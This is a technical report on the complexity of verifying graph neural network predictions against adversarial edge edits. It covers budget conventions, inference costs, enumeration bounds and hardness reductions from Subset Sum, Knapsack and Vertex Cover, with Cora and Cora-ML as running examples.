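# The computational complexity of verifying graph neural network predictions against edge insertions and deletions

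## The problem and the terms it is stated in

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. GNNs are commonly used for node classification, in which the network labels each node using that node's data and the data of the nodes joined to it. Adding or removing a few edges can therefore sometimes change a node's label even when the node's own data stay the same. Robustness verification is the task of proving that no edit from a stated set changes a given node's label. The computing time this proof needs depends heavily on the kind of network and the limits on the edits.

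Citation graphs are a standard test case. One of the datasets used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) is Cora, which has 2,708 machine-learning papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, and 1,433 word features per paper. The model has to sort the papers into seven topics, which *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Suppose the model classifies one paper under "neural networks", and an adversary may then either delete two of the links around that paper or insert a link to a paper on theory. The verification problem is to decide whether the predicted topic stays the same under every change the adversary is allowed to make.

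Small changes to a graph often change a graph neural network's prediction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced a search procedure for harmful edits to edges and features, and a few edits were enough to lower classification accuracy significantly. Such a search can show that a prediction is vulnerable, but *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) stresses that failing to find an attack does not show that there is none. Worst-case guarantees are harder to get, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still describes them as a limited goal.

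### From a graph to a label

V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. An edge (u, v) points from u to v, which makes u an incoming neighbour of v. Kipf and Welling treated each citation in Cora as running both ways. Much of the verification literature keeps edge directions, which affect the budgets below. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that in Cora records which words occur in the document.

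A message-passing network transforms these vectors in layers. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, define layer ℓ as

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(C^{(\ell)} h_v^{(\ell-1)} + A^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\} + b^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature vector of node v, N(v) is the set of its incoming neighbours, and aggr is the entrywise sum, mean or maximum of their vectors. The matrices C and A and the vector b are learned weights. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. After L layers, a node's vector depends on all nodes up to L steps away, so an edit can change a node's predicted label even if it doesn't touch that node's own edges. Zügner and colleagues call an attack an influencer attack if the adversary controls only nodes other than the target, and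 a direct attack otherwise.

PageRank-based models first score each node from its own features alone, then average these scores over the graph using weights from a random walk (personalized PageRank).

Either way, the computation ends with one number per class for each node, the class scores, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many models then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but softmax preserves their order, so a verifier can ignore it. The margin against a rival class c is

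$$m_c = \text{score of the predicted class} - \text{score of } c.$$

A paper in Cora has six margins, one for each rival topic, and its predicted label changes when any of them turns negative. The worst-case margin is the smallest value the adversary can force over all permitted edits and all rivals. Verifying the prediction means finding the sign of this margin.

Papers differ on how to treat a margin of exactly zero, meaning a tie between two scores. Liu and colleagues count a tie as a successful attack, whereas Lu and colleagues count the prediction as unchanged. The difference matters only for exact ties, but anyone comparing two tools on the same node should know which rule each one uses.

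### What the adversary may edit

An edge edit inserts a missing edge or deletes an existing one. The usual way to describe the adversary's options comes from *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019), which presented the first method for proving robustness to changes in graph structure. It defines a set F of node pairs, called fragile edges, and the adversary chooses which of these pairs are connected in the graph. F can include pairs that have no edge in the original graph. All pairs outside F stay as they are. Bojchevski and Günnemann list the fixed edges as a separate set, which Liu and colleagues drop as redundant.

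Two kinds of limit apply on top of this. The total budget Δ caps the number of edits in the whole graph, and the per-node budget δ_v caps the number at node v. A graph with edge set E′ is admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. $E \setminus F \subseteq E' \subseteq E \cup F$, so that every edit lies in F;
2. $|E \setminus E'| + |E' \setminus E| \le \Delta$, so that deletions and insertions together stay within the total budget;
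3. at every node v, the number of edits that count towards v is at most δ_v.

The original graph is always admissible, since the adversary may make no changes. A total budget equal to the size of F restricts nothing, and neither does a per-node budget equal to the number of fragile edges at the node. The definition therefore covers adversaries with either budget alone as well as those with both.

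The choice of F determines which attacks are possible. If F = E, the adversary can only delete edges. If F contains only pairs that have no edge yet, the adversary can only insert them. If F contains both kinds of pair, the adversary can mix insertions with deletions, and F = V × V lets it change any pair in the graph. Cora-ML, a related citation graph on which Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their method, has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges. A deletion-only attack on it therefore has at most 8,416 fragile edges, while V × V contains about 9 million ordered pairs.

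This is one reason why tests on single nodes often permit only deletions. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another. Deletions can't add to the set of nodes that can influence the target in an L-layer network, so a verifier can discard the rest of the graph, whereas a single insertion can link the target to any node. F can also be much smaller than either extreme. It might contain only the links of a few accounts that the adversary controls or, if there is no adversary, the links that may or may not exist according to the data.

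An invented example shows how F and the budgets interact. A one-layer network with sum aggregation and no ReLU classifies a target paper t, and we consider only the margin of "neural networks" over "theory". The target's own features contribute 2 to this margin. Three incoming neighbours a, b and c contribute 2, 1 and −1, so the margin is 4. A fourth paper d has no edge to t, but adding one would contribute −3. The total budget is two edits.

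- Deletion-only, with F = {(a,t), (b,t), (c,t)}: the best the adversary can do is to delete the edges from a and b, which leaves a margin of 1. The label is safe.
- Insertion-only, with F = {(d,t)}: inserting the edge from d also leaves 1, and the label is safe again.
- Mixed, with all four pairs in F: deleting the edge from a and inserting the one from d gives 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and the label flips.

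A node's prediction can therefore withstand deletions alone and insertions alone, yet change when the adversary combines them under the same total budget. The example is easy to solve because each edit shifts the margin by a fixed amount. With mean aggregation, removing one neighbour also changes the weight of all the others, and with several layers and the ReLU, the effect of one edit can depend on which other edits the adversary makes.

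### Which edges count towards a node's budget

Condition 3 does not specify which edits "count towards" a node v. Bojchevski and Günnemann count edits to v's outgoing edges, while Lu and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, count edits to its incoming edges. Each convention suits the model it is used with, because a PageRank walker at a node picks among its outgoing edges, whereas a message-passing layer aggregates over incoming ones.

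However, budgets on incoming and outgoing edges define different adversaries. Under a per-node budget of one, the mixed attack on t is illegal if the budget counts incoming edges, because both edits change edges into t. It is legal if the budget counts outgoing edges, because one edit belongs to a and the other to d. In general, a budget on outgoing edges lets the adversary rewrite the whole list of nodes that point to the target, one edit per source, unless a total budget or a small F prevents it. A robustness result for "one edit per node" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which edges the budget counts.

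| Work | Total budget | Per-node budget | Edges counted at a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | B | b_v | outgoing |
| Hojny and colleagues | Q | q_v | incoming |
| Liu and colleagues | Δ | δ_v | incoming |
| Lu and colleagues | Δ | δ, the same for every node | incoming |

The distinction disappears in an undirected graph, where each edit counts against the budgets of both its endpoints. Hojny and colleagues also treat this case, using 2Q instead of Q in their formula for the total budget because each undirected edge occupies two entries in the adjacency matrix. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) splits the budget further, with separate totals for insertions and deletions, which makes sense where, for example, it is easier to create a fake link than to remove a real one.

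### A trained model that stays fixed

Some of the works above also let the adversary alter node features. In the problem considered here, the features and weights stay fixed. The adversary edits the graph after training, and the model then runs on the edited graph. The literature calls this an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the edited graph, so its weights depend on the edits.

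Zügner and colleagues regard the evasion setting as unrealistic for node classification of this kind, because the model usually trains on the same graph it later labels, so an operator would have to retrain it after the graph changes. The objection is fair, since a proof of robustness for fixed weights no longer applies once the model is retrained. In the poisoning setting, however, the search for the worst edit has to include an entire training run, and the exact methods discussed here do not address that problem.

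### Two opposite questions

With the model, the graph, the features, the target node, F and the budgets all given, one can ask two yes-or-no questions:

- Attack existence: does some admissible graph change the target's predicted class?
- Robustness verification: does every admissible graph leave it unchanged?

The two questions always have opposite answers. An exact verifier always answers correctly, given enough time. A one-sided test is right whenever it reports "robust", but it may fail to recognise a robust node. Such a test typically computes a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, the node is robust; if it is negative, the node may or may not be robust.

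In principle, both questions can be answered by trying every admissible graph, because there are finitely many. Complexity theory describes how the time needed grows with the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Roughly speaking, doubling the input then multiplies the time by a bounded factor, whereas under exponential growth one more fragile edge may double the time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms.

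NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. Attack existence is in NP, with the list of edits as the proof. To check it, one confirms that each edit lies in F, counts the edits against the budgets, runs the model once on the edited graph and compares the class scores. This takes little more computation than one prediction. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof. Robustness verification is in coNP because the list of edits in a successful attack proves that the prediction is not robust. A single edited graph cannot prove that a prediction is robust, because robustness depends on all the other allowed graphs too.

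A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then solve X too, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, and coNP-complete problems are likewise the hardest in coNP. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it.

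If any NP-complete problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would have one. The conjecture that no such algorithm exists, P ≠ NP, is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. All the hardness results on edge edits assume this conjecture or a related one. They concern the worst inputs of each size, so the prediction for a particular node in Cora may still be quick to verify.

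Authors often use these labels loosely. Lu and colleagues call the robustness problem "NP-complete" in their main text but prove in their appendix that it is coNP-complete. Bojchevski and Günnemann apply "NP-hard" to the optimisation problem of finding the worst-case margin, whose solution would answer both yes-or-no questions. The loose usage doesn't matter for running time, because swapping "yes" and "no" turns a polynomial-time algorithm for attack existence into one for robustness verification. But it makes it unclear which answer has a short proof. From here on, attack existence is the NP question and robustness verification is the coNP question, even where the original papers use a single label for both.

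## What one prediction costs and what trying every edit set costs

Any method that looks for an attack, or tries to rule one out, has to work out what the model would predict on edited graphs. The basic unit for measuring such methods is therefore inference time, the time to compute one prediction on one graph. It determines how quickly one can check a proposed attack and how many edit sets one can test by trial and error.

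### The two terms of a message-passing layer

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the simplest case. If the vectors of all nodes form the rows of a matrix H, one layer computes

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W).$$

Here W is a learned weight matrix and σ is a function such as ReLU. The matrix Â records which nodes share an edge, with a self-loop at every node. Its entry for two linked nodes u and v is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d_u$ is the number of edges at u plus one for the self-loop.

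Suppose each vector has F entries before and after the layer. Multiplying by W costs F² multiplications per node, because each of the F outputs is a weighted sum of F inputs. Multiplying by Â costs F per edge, because each edge carries one vector of F numbers. Over L layers this gives

$$O(L|E|F + L|V|F^2).$$

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Graph Neural Networks via Bidirectional Propagation*, give this bound for both training and inference. They argue that the first term is the bottleneck in practice, because hardware parallelises the dense matrix products in the second so well. The second term looks larger in the bound, since a typical node has far fewer edges than features.

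Using one F for every layer makes the bound simple but very loose. *Decoupling the Depth and Scope of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) counts the operations with each layer's actual width, so layer ℓ takes $|E|d_{\ell-1} + |V|d_{\ell-1}d_\ell$ operations, where $d_\ell$ is the length of the vectors after layer ℓ. For a two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units on Cora-ML, which has 2,879 features per paper and seven classes, the formula gives about 578 million multiplications, ignoring self-loops. Setting F to 2,879 throughout gives about 50 billion, 86 times as many.

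Of those 578 million, 552 million go into multiplying the original features by the first weight matrix. This product doesn't depend on the edges, so a verifier can compute it once and reuse it for every edited graph. Each further prediction then takes about 1.9 million multiplications.

### Attention and random sampling

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced graph attention networks (GATs), which replace the degree-based weights in Â with learned ones. A layer first multiplies every node's vector by a weight matrix. It then computes a score for each edge from the vectors at its two ends, turns the scores around each node into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors. With F input and F′ output features, this takes O(|V|FF′ + |E|F′) time, the same form as for a GCN. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*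 (2021) points out that each edge score is built from one number per endpoint, which the layer can compute once per node rather than once per edge. The weighted sum still takes O(F′) operations per edge.

That count is for one attention head, and GATs usually run several in parallel, which multiplies the number of operations. Constant factors also affect the running time. In *Predict then Propagate*, Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) timed one training pass on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, at 48 milliseconds for a GCN and 1,030 for a GAT.

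GraphSAGE randomly samples a fixed number of each node's neighbours in each layer instead of reading all of them, as *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) describes. The computation for one target is therefore proportional to the product of the sample sizes, however many neighbours the nodes have. Typical sizes are 10 and 25 for two layers, according to *Large Graph Convolutional Network Training with GPU-Oriented Data Communication Architecture* (2021), and the sampling happens at inference as well as in training. With s samples per node, Chen and colleagues put the computation for all nodes at $O(|V|s^LF + |V|s^{L-1}F^2)$, which is exponential in the number of layers.

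For verification, the randomness is a bigger problem than the running time. Two runs on the same graph can give the same node different labels, so whether an edit "changes the label" is not well defined. One solution is to use all neighbours at prediction time, which turns GraphSAGE into an ordinary message-passing network with the ordinary bound. Another is to fix the random draws. Fixing the random seed may not be enough, because one inserted edge can shift all the later draws. A safer rule would give each node a fixed random ranking of all other nodes and always use its s highest-ranked current neighbours.

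### PageRank-based models

PPNP and APPNP, the two models that Klicpera and colleagues introduced, apply all their learned weights in the first stage, where a neural network scores each node from its own features. The scores form a matrix H with |V| rows and C columns, C being the number of classes. APPNP then repeats the following step K times, starting from $Z^{(0)} = H$:

$$Z^{(k+1)} = \alpha \hat{A} Z^{(k)} + (1-\alpha)H.$$

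Here α is the follow probability, the chance that the PageRank walker follows an edge instead of jumping back to its start. Klicpera and colleagues use α for the probability of jumping back. They usually set that probability to 0.1, with K = 10, so α = 0.9 here.

*Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) notes that the propagation steps contain no learned weights. They therefore add nothing to the F² term, and they work on C numbers per node instead of F. The K steps take O(K|E|C) operations for the edges, plus a smaller number to add H back in at each step. On Cora-ML, again with 64 hidden units, computing H takes about 553 million multiplications, while sending the scores along the edges ten times takes 589,120. Edge edits leave H unchanged, so only the propagation steps have to run again.

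Exact PPNP is the limit of this process as K grows:

$$Z = \alpha' (I - \alpha\hat{A})^{-1} H, \qquad \alpha' = 1-\alpha.$$

The inverse is a dense matrix with |V|² entries, almost 9 million for Cora-ML, although the graph has only 8,416 edges. On PubMed it would have 389 million, and Klicpera and colleagues ran out of memory there. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid the inverse by solving a sparse system of linear equations. For their variant π-PPNP, which uses $D^{-1}A$ in place of Â (A is the adjacency matrix and D holds the numbers of outgoing edges), the system is

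$$(I - \alpha D^{-1}A)\,x = r,$$

where r is the difference between two columns of H. The margin between those two classes at node v is then $(1-\alpha)x_v$, so one solve gives this margin for every node in the graph. Gaussian elimination takes O(|V|³) steps, and solvers that exploit sparsity usually need far fewer.

APPNP and PPNP are not interchangeable for verification, because a proof that PPNP's margin stays positive doesn't prove that APPNP's does. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that their scores differ by $\alpha^K\hat{A}^K(H - Z)$. With α = 0.9 and ten steps, the factor $\alpha^K$ is about 0.35, and it takes 66 steps to fall below 0.001. The two models have almost the same accuracy on Cora-ML, 85.1% and 85.3%, but a particular margin can still have a different sign in each.

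### One bound for four architectures

In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, a paper on explanations that survive edge edits, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give O(L|E|F + L|V|F²) as the inference time of GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and APPNP. They cite Chen and colleagues, whose table gives this bound for GCN but a different one for GraphSAGE, and omits GAT and APPNP. For GAT, the bound leaves out the number of heads. For GraphSAGE, it holds only if the model uses all neighbours. For APPNP, it counts a multiplication by a weight matrix at every propagation step, although the model applies its weights only once. Qiu and colleagues also write APPNP with the exact inverse, and the bound doesn't cover computing that inverse.

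None of this undermines their complexity results, which require only that one prediction takes polynomial time, as it does for all these models. But it does matter to anyone who uses the formula to predict running times.

### Checking a proposed attack

Attack existence is in NP because inference takes polynomial time and checking a proposed list of edits takes little more computation than one prediction. The list also has polynomial length, with at most |V|² entries, because it contains each node pair at most once.

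The argument also requires the model to give the same output whenever it receives the same input. Qiu and colleagues assume this, describing their networks as "fixed" and "deterministic". GraphSAGE does not meet this requirement if it draws a new random sample of neighbors for each prediction.

If the weights and features are fractions, a network with sum, mean or maximum aggregation and the ReLU produces scores that are fractions of polynomial length, so the check is exact. GCN's weights contain square roots and GAT's contain exponentials, so their scores are generally irrational, and no polynomial-time method is known for comparing sums of square roots exactly in general. But software rounds every number to a fixed precision, and the rounded model can be computed in polynomial time, so membership in NP for GCN and GAT is best read as a statement about the rounded models.

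### Trying every edit set

Since checking one edit set is cheap, the obvious exact verifier checks all of them. With a total budget of k edits, the number of sets is

$$N = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{|F|}{j} \le (|F|+1)^k,$$

and the total time is N times the inference cost. Qiu and colleagues describe a general procedure of this kind. It tries all single edits, then all pairs and so on up to k, and stops as soon as one set succeeds. If no budget applies, N is $2^{|F|}$.

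For any constant k, this algorithm runs in polynomial time. For example, if the adversary can make at most two edits, attack existence is in P for every model above that has a well-defined prediction. But k appears in the exponent of the running time. The table shows the effect on Cora-ML, assuming a round figure of one millisecond per prediction. That is fairly optimistic for a full run, since *Less is More* (2025) reports inference times of 4 and 20 milliseconds for two models on the similar-sized Cora.

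| Edits allowed | Number of edit sets | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| one deletion | 8,416 | 8 seconds |
| two deletions | 35,410,320 | 10 hours |
| three deletions | about 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3 years |
| one edit to any ordered node pair | 8,970,025 | 2.5 hours |
| two edits to any ordered node pairs | about 4.0 × 10¹³ | 1,275 years |

Allowing insertions increases the work more than allowing a third deletion does. There are about a thousand times as many node pairs as edges, so each additional edit multiplies the work by a factor about a thousand times larger than it would with deletions alone. A better algorithm might move k out of the exponent, but Bojchevski and Günnemann's W[1]-hardness result makes this unlikely for PageRank-based models with a total budget.

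### Recomputing only what an edit changes

Most of these edit sets don't need a full prediction. In an L-layer message-passing network without degree normalisation, an edge (u, v) can affect the target t only if v can reach t in at most L − 1 steps, so a verifier can ignore more distant edits. This is because changing v's vector takes one layer, and each step from v towards t takes another. With two layers, only edges into t or into one of its incoming neighbours matter. Klicpera and colleagues report that the average shortest path in the largest connected part of Cora-ML is 5.3 steps long, so a two-layer network's prediction usually depends on only a small part of the graph.

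The relevant part of the graph grows quickly with depth. If every node has d incoming edges, it contains at most $1 + d + \dots + d^L$ nodes. *Decoupling the Depth and Scope of Graph Neural Networks* calls this growth "neighbor explosion". APPNP with ten steps reaches ten hops, which covers most of a graph like Cora-ML.

For edits that can affect the prediction, a verifier can store all the vectors from the original graph and update only those that change. After an edit to (u, v), only v's vector changes at the first layer. At layer ℓ, a vector can change only if its node lies within ℓ − 1 steps of v, and the verifier can skip nodes that cannot reach t in the remaining layers. With sum aggregation, the verifier updates v by adding or subtracting one vector. Mean aggregation also needs a stored neighbour count. Maximum aggregation may require rechecking all of v's neighbours, because a deletion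 can remove the one that supplied the largest entry.

In a two-layer sum network with 64 hidden units and seven classes, an edit at an incoming neighbour of the target changes one hidden vector and then the target's scores. If the transformed features are already stored, updating both takes roughly 500 operations, compared with 1.9 million for running the GCN on the whole graph. A GCN update takes more operations than the sum network's because an edit changes the degrees of both endpoints, which rescales every message either one sends.

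PageRank-based models have no such boundary, since every node that the walker can reach from the target contributes to its score. They do have a convenient algebraic structure. In π-PPNP, any change to the outgoing edges of u alters just one row of $D^{-1}A$. Let δ be the change in that row, x the solution for the original graph and g the solution of the same system with a 1 at position u and zeros elsewhere on the right-hand side. The standard formula for a one-row change then gives

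$$x'_t = x_t + \frac{\alpha\, g_t\,(\delta\cdot x)}{1-\alpha\,(\delta\cdot g)}.$$

After solving for x and g once, a verifier can evaluate any set of edits to u's outgoing edges in time proportional to the number of edges involved. Edits at several nodes interact and need further corrections.

These shortcuts reduce the computation per edit set, sometimes by a factor of thousands. The number of sets that matter depends instead on the node degrees and the budgets.

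### When only polynomially many edit sets matter

Verification is easy for message-passing networks without degree normalisation when three quantities are all constant: the number of layers L, the largest number d of incoming edges at any node, and a per-node budget b on incoming edges. The argument is derived here from the definitions and is not a theorem from the papers above.

In any admissible graph, each node has at most D = d + b incoming edges. At most

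$$M = 1 + D + D^2 + \dots + D^{L-1}$$

nodes can therefore reach the target in L − 1 steps or fewer, and the target's label depends only on the incoming edges of these nodes. Now take any successful attack and undo all its edits elsewhere. The smaller attack still respects F and the budgets, since undoing edits only lowers the counts. It also gives the target the same scores. So if any attack succeeds, one with at most bM edits succeeds.

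A verifier can list these smaller attacks by starting at the target. It chooses up to b incoming pairs to edit there, moves to the incoming neighbours in the edited graph, and repeats this until it has covered L − 1 steps. There are at most $(|V|+1)^b$ choices at each node, so there are at most $(|V|+1)^{bM}$ edit sets. Since b and M are constants, this number is polynomial in the size of the graph, even if the adversary's total number of edits is unlimited.

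A polynomial number of edit sets can still be too many to try. With two layers, at most three incoming edges per node and a budget of one edit per node, M is 5. On a graph with as many nodes as Cora-ML, the bound is then 2,996⁵, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ edit sets. There are far fewer if only deletions are allowed. The target and its three neighbours have at most 12 incoming edges in total, and removing at most one per node gives 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. Even with no limit on deletions, there are only 2¹² = 4,096, whatever the size of the graph.

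All three constants matter, and real graphs can exceed the one that bounds degrees. Citation graphs tend to contain a few heavily cited papers, and a target with 50 incoming edges has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of deletions if no budget applies. The argument also fails for a budget on outgoing edges, because it doesn't limit edits to the target's incoming edges. With ten layers, M in the example would be 349,525, far more than the number of nodes in Cora-ML, so the bound would be useless there.

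For a GCN, the area where edits matter is slightly larger. The message from a node exactly L steps from the target has a weight that depends on that node's degree, so edits to its edges matter too, even if they connect it to a node more than L steps from the target. For an undirected graph, with d and b now applying to all edges at a node, M becomes $1 + D + \dots + D^L$. The exponent is still constant, but in the two-layer example with D = 4 it rises from 5 to 21.

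## Why verification is hard for message-passing networks

Verification can be tractable even with exponentially many edit sets, because an algorithm may find the worst set without trying the others. Whether it can depends on how the effects of different edits combine. In a single linear layer the effects add up, so a verifier can rank the edits individually. One hidden ReLU layer is enough to make the problem NP-hard.

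### A single linear layer

Take one layer with sum aggregation and no ReLU, and consider the target t's margin over one rival class. An incoming neighbour u contributes a fixed amount $w_u$ to this margin, whatever other neighbours t has. Deleting the edge (u, t) therefore lowers the margin by $w_u$, and inserting it where it is missing lowers the margin by $-w_u$. If h(e) is this harm for a fragile edge e, the margin after a set S of edits is

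$$m(S) = m(\emptyset) - \sum_{e \in S} h(e).$$

To find the worst S, the verifier ranks the fragile edges that point into t from most to least harmful. It then takes edits from the top until it has used up the budget or no remaining edit has positive harm. The result is exact, because swapping a chosen edit for one further down the list can never increase the total harm. The verifier repeats this for each rival class.

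In the earlier example with neighbours a, b and c and the unlinked paper d, inserting the edge from d has a harm of 3, and deleting the edges from a, b and c has harms of 2, 1 and −1 respectively. The two most harmful edits are the insertion from d and the deletion from a, which together form the mixed attack that flips the label.

This procedure can handle per-node budgets on both incoming and outgoing edges. A budget on incoming edges caps the number of edits at the smaller of Δ and δ_t. A budget on outgoing edges only removes sources whose budget is zero, since each source has just one possible edge to t.

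On Cora-ML, 2,995 node pairs point to any given target, so trial and error would have to check about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sets of ten edits. The verifier only has to sort 2,995 numbers once for each of the six rival classes.

Mean aggregation takes slightly more work because each edit also changes the number of neighbours. Fixing the number of deletions i and insertions j determines how many neighbours t ends up with, so the effects of the edits are additive again. The verifier can then combine the i most harmful deletions with the j most harmful insertions, and repeat this for every pair (i, j) within the budget.

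### One hidden ReLU layer

Subset Sum is the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the given positive integers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to exactly a given positive integer $T$. The reduction below was derived for this report and is a close variant of the published one, which follows later.

The graph contains the target t, n nodes with features $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and one more node with feature −T. The edge from this last node to t is present and fixed. The edges from the other n nodes to t are missing and fragile, and the budget lets the adversary insert any number of them. Let s be the sum of the features of t's incoming neighbours. Then s is the sum of the $a_i$ whose edges the adversary inserts, minus T.

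At t, a two-layer network with sum aggregation computes the following:

1. Layer one produces the two numbers ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). One of them is |s| and the other is 0, so they add up to |s|.
2. Layer two gives the current class a constant score of ½ and the rival class a score of ReLU(1 − |s|).

Since all features are integers, so is s. If s = 0, the rival scores 1 and wins. Otherwise |s| is at least 1, and the rival scores 0 and loses. The label therefore flips exactly when the chosen features add up to T, so deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard even for this one small network.

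The table shows some of the possible attacks when the features are 3, 5, 8 and 12.

| Edges inserted from | s if T = 16 | Rival's score | s if T = 14 | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no node | −16 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 12 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 and 8 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 and 12 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 5 and 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| all four | 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

For T = 16, the adversary succeeds with the edges from 3, 5 and 8. For T = 14, none of the 16 subsets works, so the node is robust, although two of the subsets miss by only one.

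Ranking the edits doesn't help here, because with T = 16 the margin stays at ½ after any single insertion or pair of insertions. It changes only when the three right edges are all present, and inserting the fourth restores the original label. A greedy search that always moves s as close to zero as possible also fails. It starts with 12, gets within one of the target by adding 3 or 5, and then can't improve further.

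Lu and colleagues also apply the ReLU to the class scores, which can make verifying even a one-layer network hard. The proof, also derived here, uses Knapsack, the NP-complete problem of choosing items with a total weight of at most W and a total value of at least V. Each item is a possible neighbour of t. Inserting its edge lowers the rival class's score by the item's weight and the current class's score by the item's weight plus its value. The rival's score starts at W + ½ and the current class's at W + V. If the chosen items weigh more than W in total, the ReLU sets the rival's score to zero, so the rival can't win. Otherwise, the rival wins exactly when the items' total value is at least V. The proof assumes that a tie leaves the label unchanged.

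### Large numbers and small ones

The Subset Sum reduction shows hardness only for large numbers written in binary. A simple algorithm solves Subset Sum by going through the $a_i$ one at a time and keeping a list of all the sums up to T reachable so far. This takes about nT steps. Each extra decimal digit in T makes the list up to ten times longer, so the running time is polynomial in the value of T but exponential in its number of digits.

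This limits what the reduction implies for real software. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every integer exactly only up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. With 100 possible neighbours and T below that limit, the algorithm needs at most 1.7 billion simple steps, which takes seconds. In Cora, where every feature is 0 or 1, the sum in this one-feature network would depend only on how many neighbours of t have each value.

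Verification is still hard without large numbers if the network has a third layer and there is a total budget. Another reduction derived here shows this. It starts from Vertex Cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some k nodes of a given graph H touch all of its edges.

The new graph has a source node x with feature 1, and all other nodes have feature 0. It has one node for every node of H and one for every edge of H, plus the target t. Each edge of H becomes a node with two incoming edges, one from each of its endpoints, and t has an incoming edge from each of these edge-nodes. The fragile edges run from x to the copies of H's nodes. All of them are missing at first, and the total budget is k. The layers then work as follows:

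1. In layer one, the copy of a node of H gets the value 1 if the adversary has inserted its edge from x, and 0 otherwise.
2. In layer two, an edge-node gets ReLU(1 − the sum of its neighbours' values). This is 1 if the adversary has chosen neither endpoint, and 0 otherwise.
3. In layer three, the current class scores ½ at t, and the rival scores ReLU(1 − the number of untouched edges).

The rival wins exactly when the k insertions touch every edge of H. The network is the same for every H, all features are 0 or 1, and no intermediate value exceeds the number of edges in H. Without the total budget, the instance would be trivial because the adversary could insert every fragile edge. A budget of one incoming edit per node would not restrict the adversary, since each node has at most one fragile edge pointing to it.

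### The theorem of Lu, Tan and Benedikt

In their main text, Lu and colleagues describe robustness verification as hard "even for a fixed GNN and a very simple update model", but the exact result in their appendix depends on the aggregation. For sum and mean, they each time give a fixed network for which it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given node is robust. For max, they prove coNP-completeness only when the network is part of the input. All three proofs reduce from Subset Sum and adapt earlier arguments about ordinary feedforward networks.

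The reduction for sum uses a node v with feature 0, n neighbours with features $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and a neighbour $u_0$ with feature −t, where t is now the target sum of the subset. All n + 1 edges into v are present and fragile, so the adversary can only delete edges. The total budget is n, and there is no per-node budget.

Lu and colleagues use the same first layer as above, which turns the neighbour sum into two numbers that add up to its absolute value. Their second layer gives class 1 a constant score of ½ and class 2 a score equal to the absolute value. The sum is normally not zero in the original graph, so the network predicts class 2. To change the prediction, the adversary has to delete edges until the sum is zero, which puts class 2's score below class 1's ½. With the features 3, 5, 8 and 12 and the number 16, deleting the edge to 12 is enough, because 3 + 5 + 8 − 16 = 0.

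The total budget is limited to n deletions because an adversary who could delete all n + 1 edges would always get a sum of zero, whether or not Subset Sum has a solution. With n deletions, at least one neighbour remains. If $u_0$ is not among the remaining neighbours, the sum is positive and the network still predicts class 2. A successful attack must therefore keep $u_0$ and a set of numbers that add up to t.

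The written proof contains two slips, but the theorem still holds. The equivalence is given for robustness "with class 1", but it should be class 2, which is the original prediction and the class for which the argument works. The claim that the original sum can never be zero is also wrong when all the numbers add up to t. In that case, taking all the numbers solves the Subset Sum instance, so a reduction can handle it separately.

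Mean aggregation divides the sum by the number of remaining neighbours, so a small nonzero sum can give a mean whose absolute value is below the threshold of ½. For example, 5, 8 and −14 have a sum of −1 but a mean of −1/3, so the network would predict class 1 even though 5 + 8 is not 14. Lu and colleagues prevent this by multiplying every feature by n + 1. Since there are at most n + 1 neighbours, any nonzero sum then gives a mean of at least 1 in absolute value. In the example, the factor is 5 and the mean becomes −5/3.

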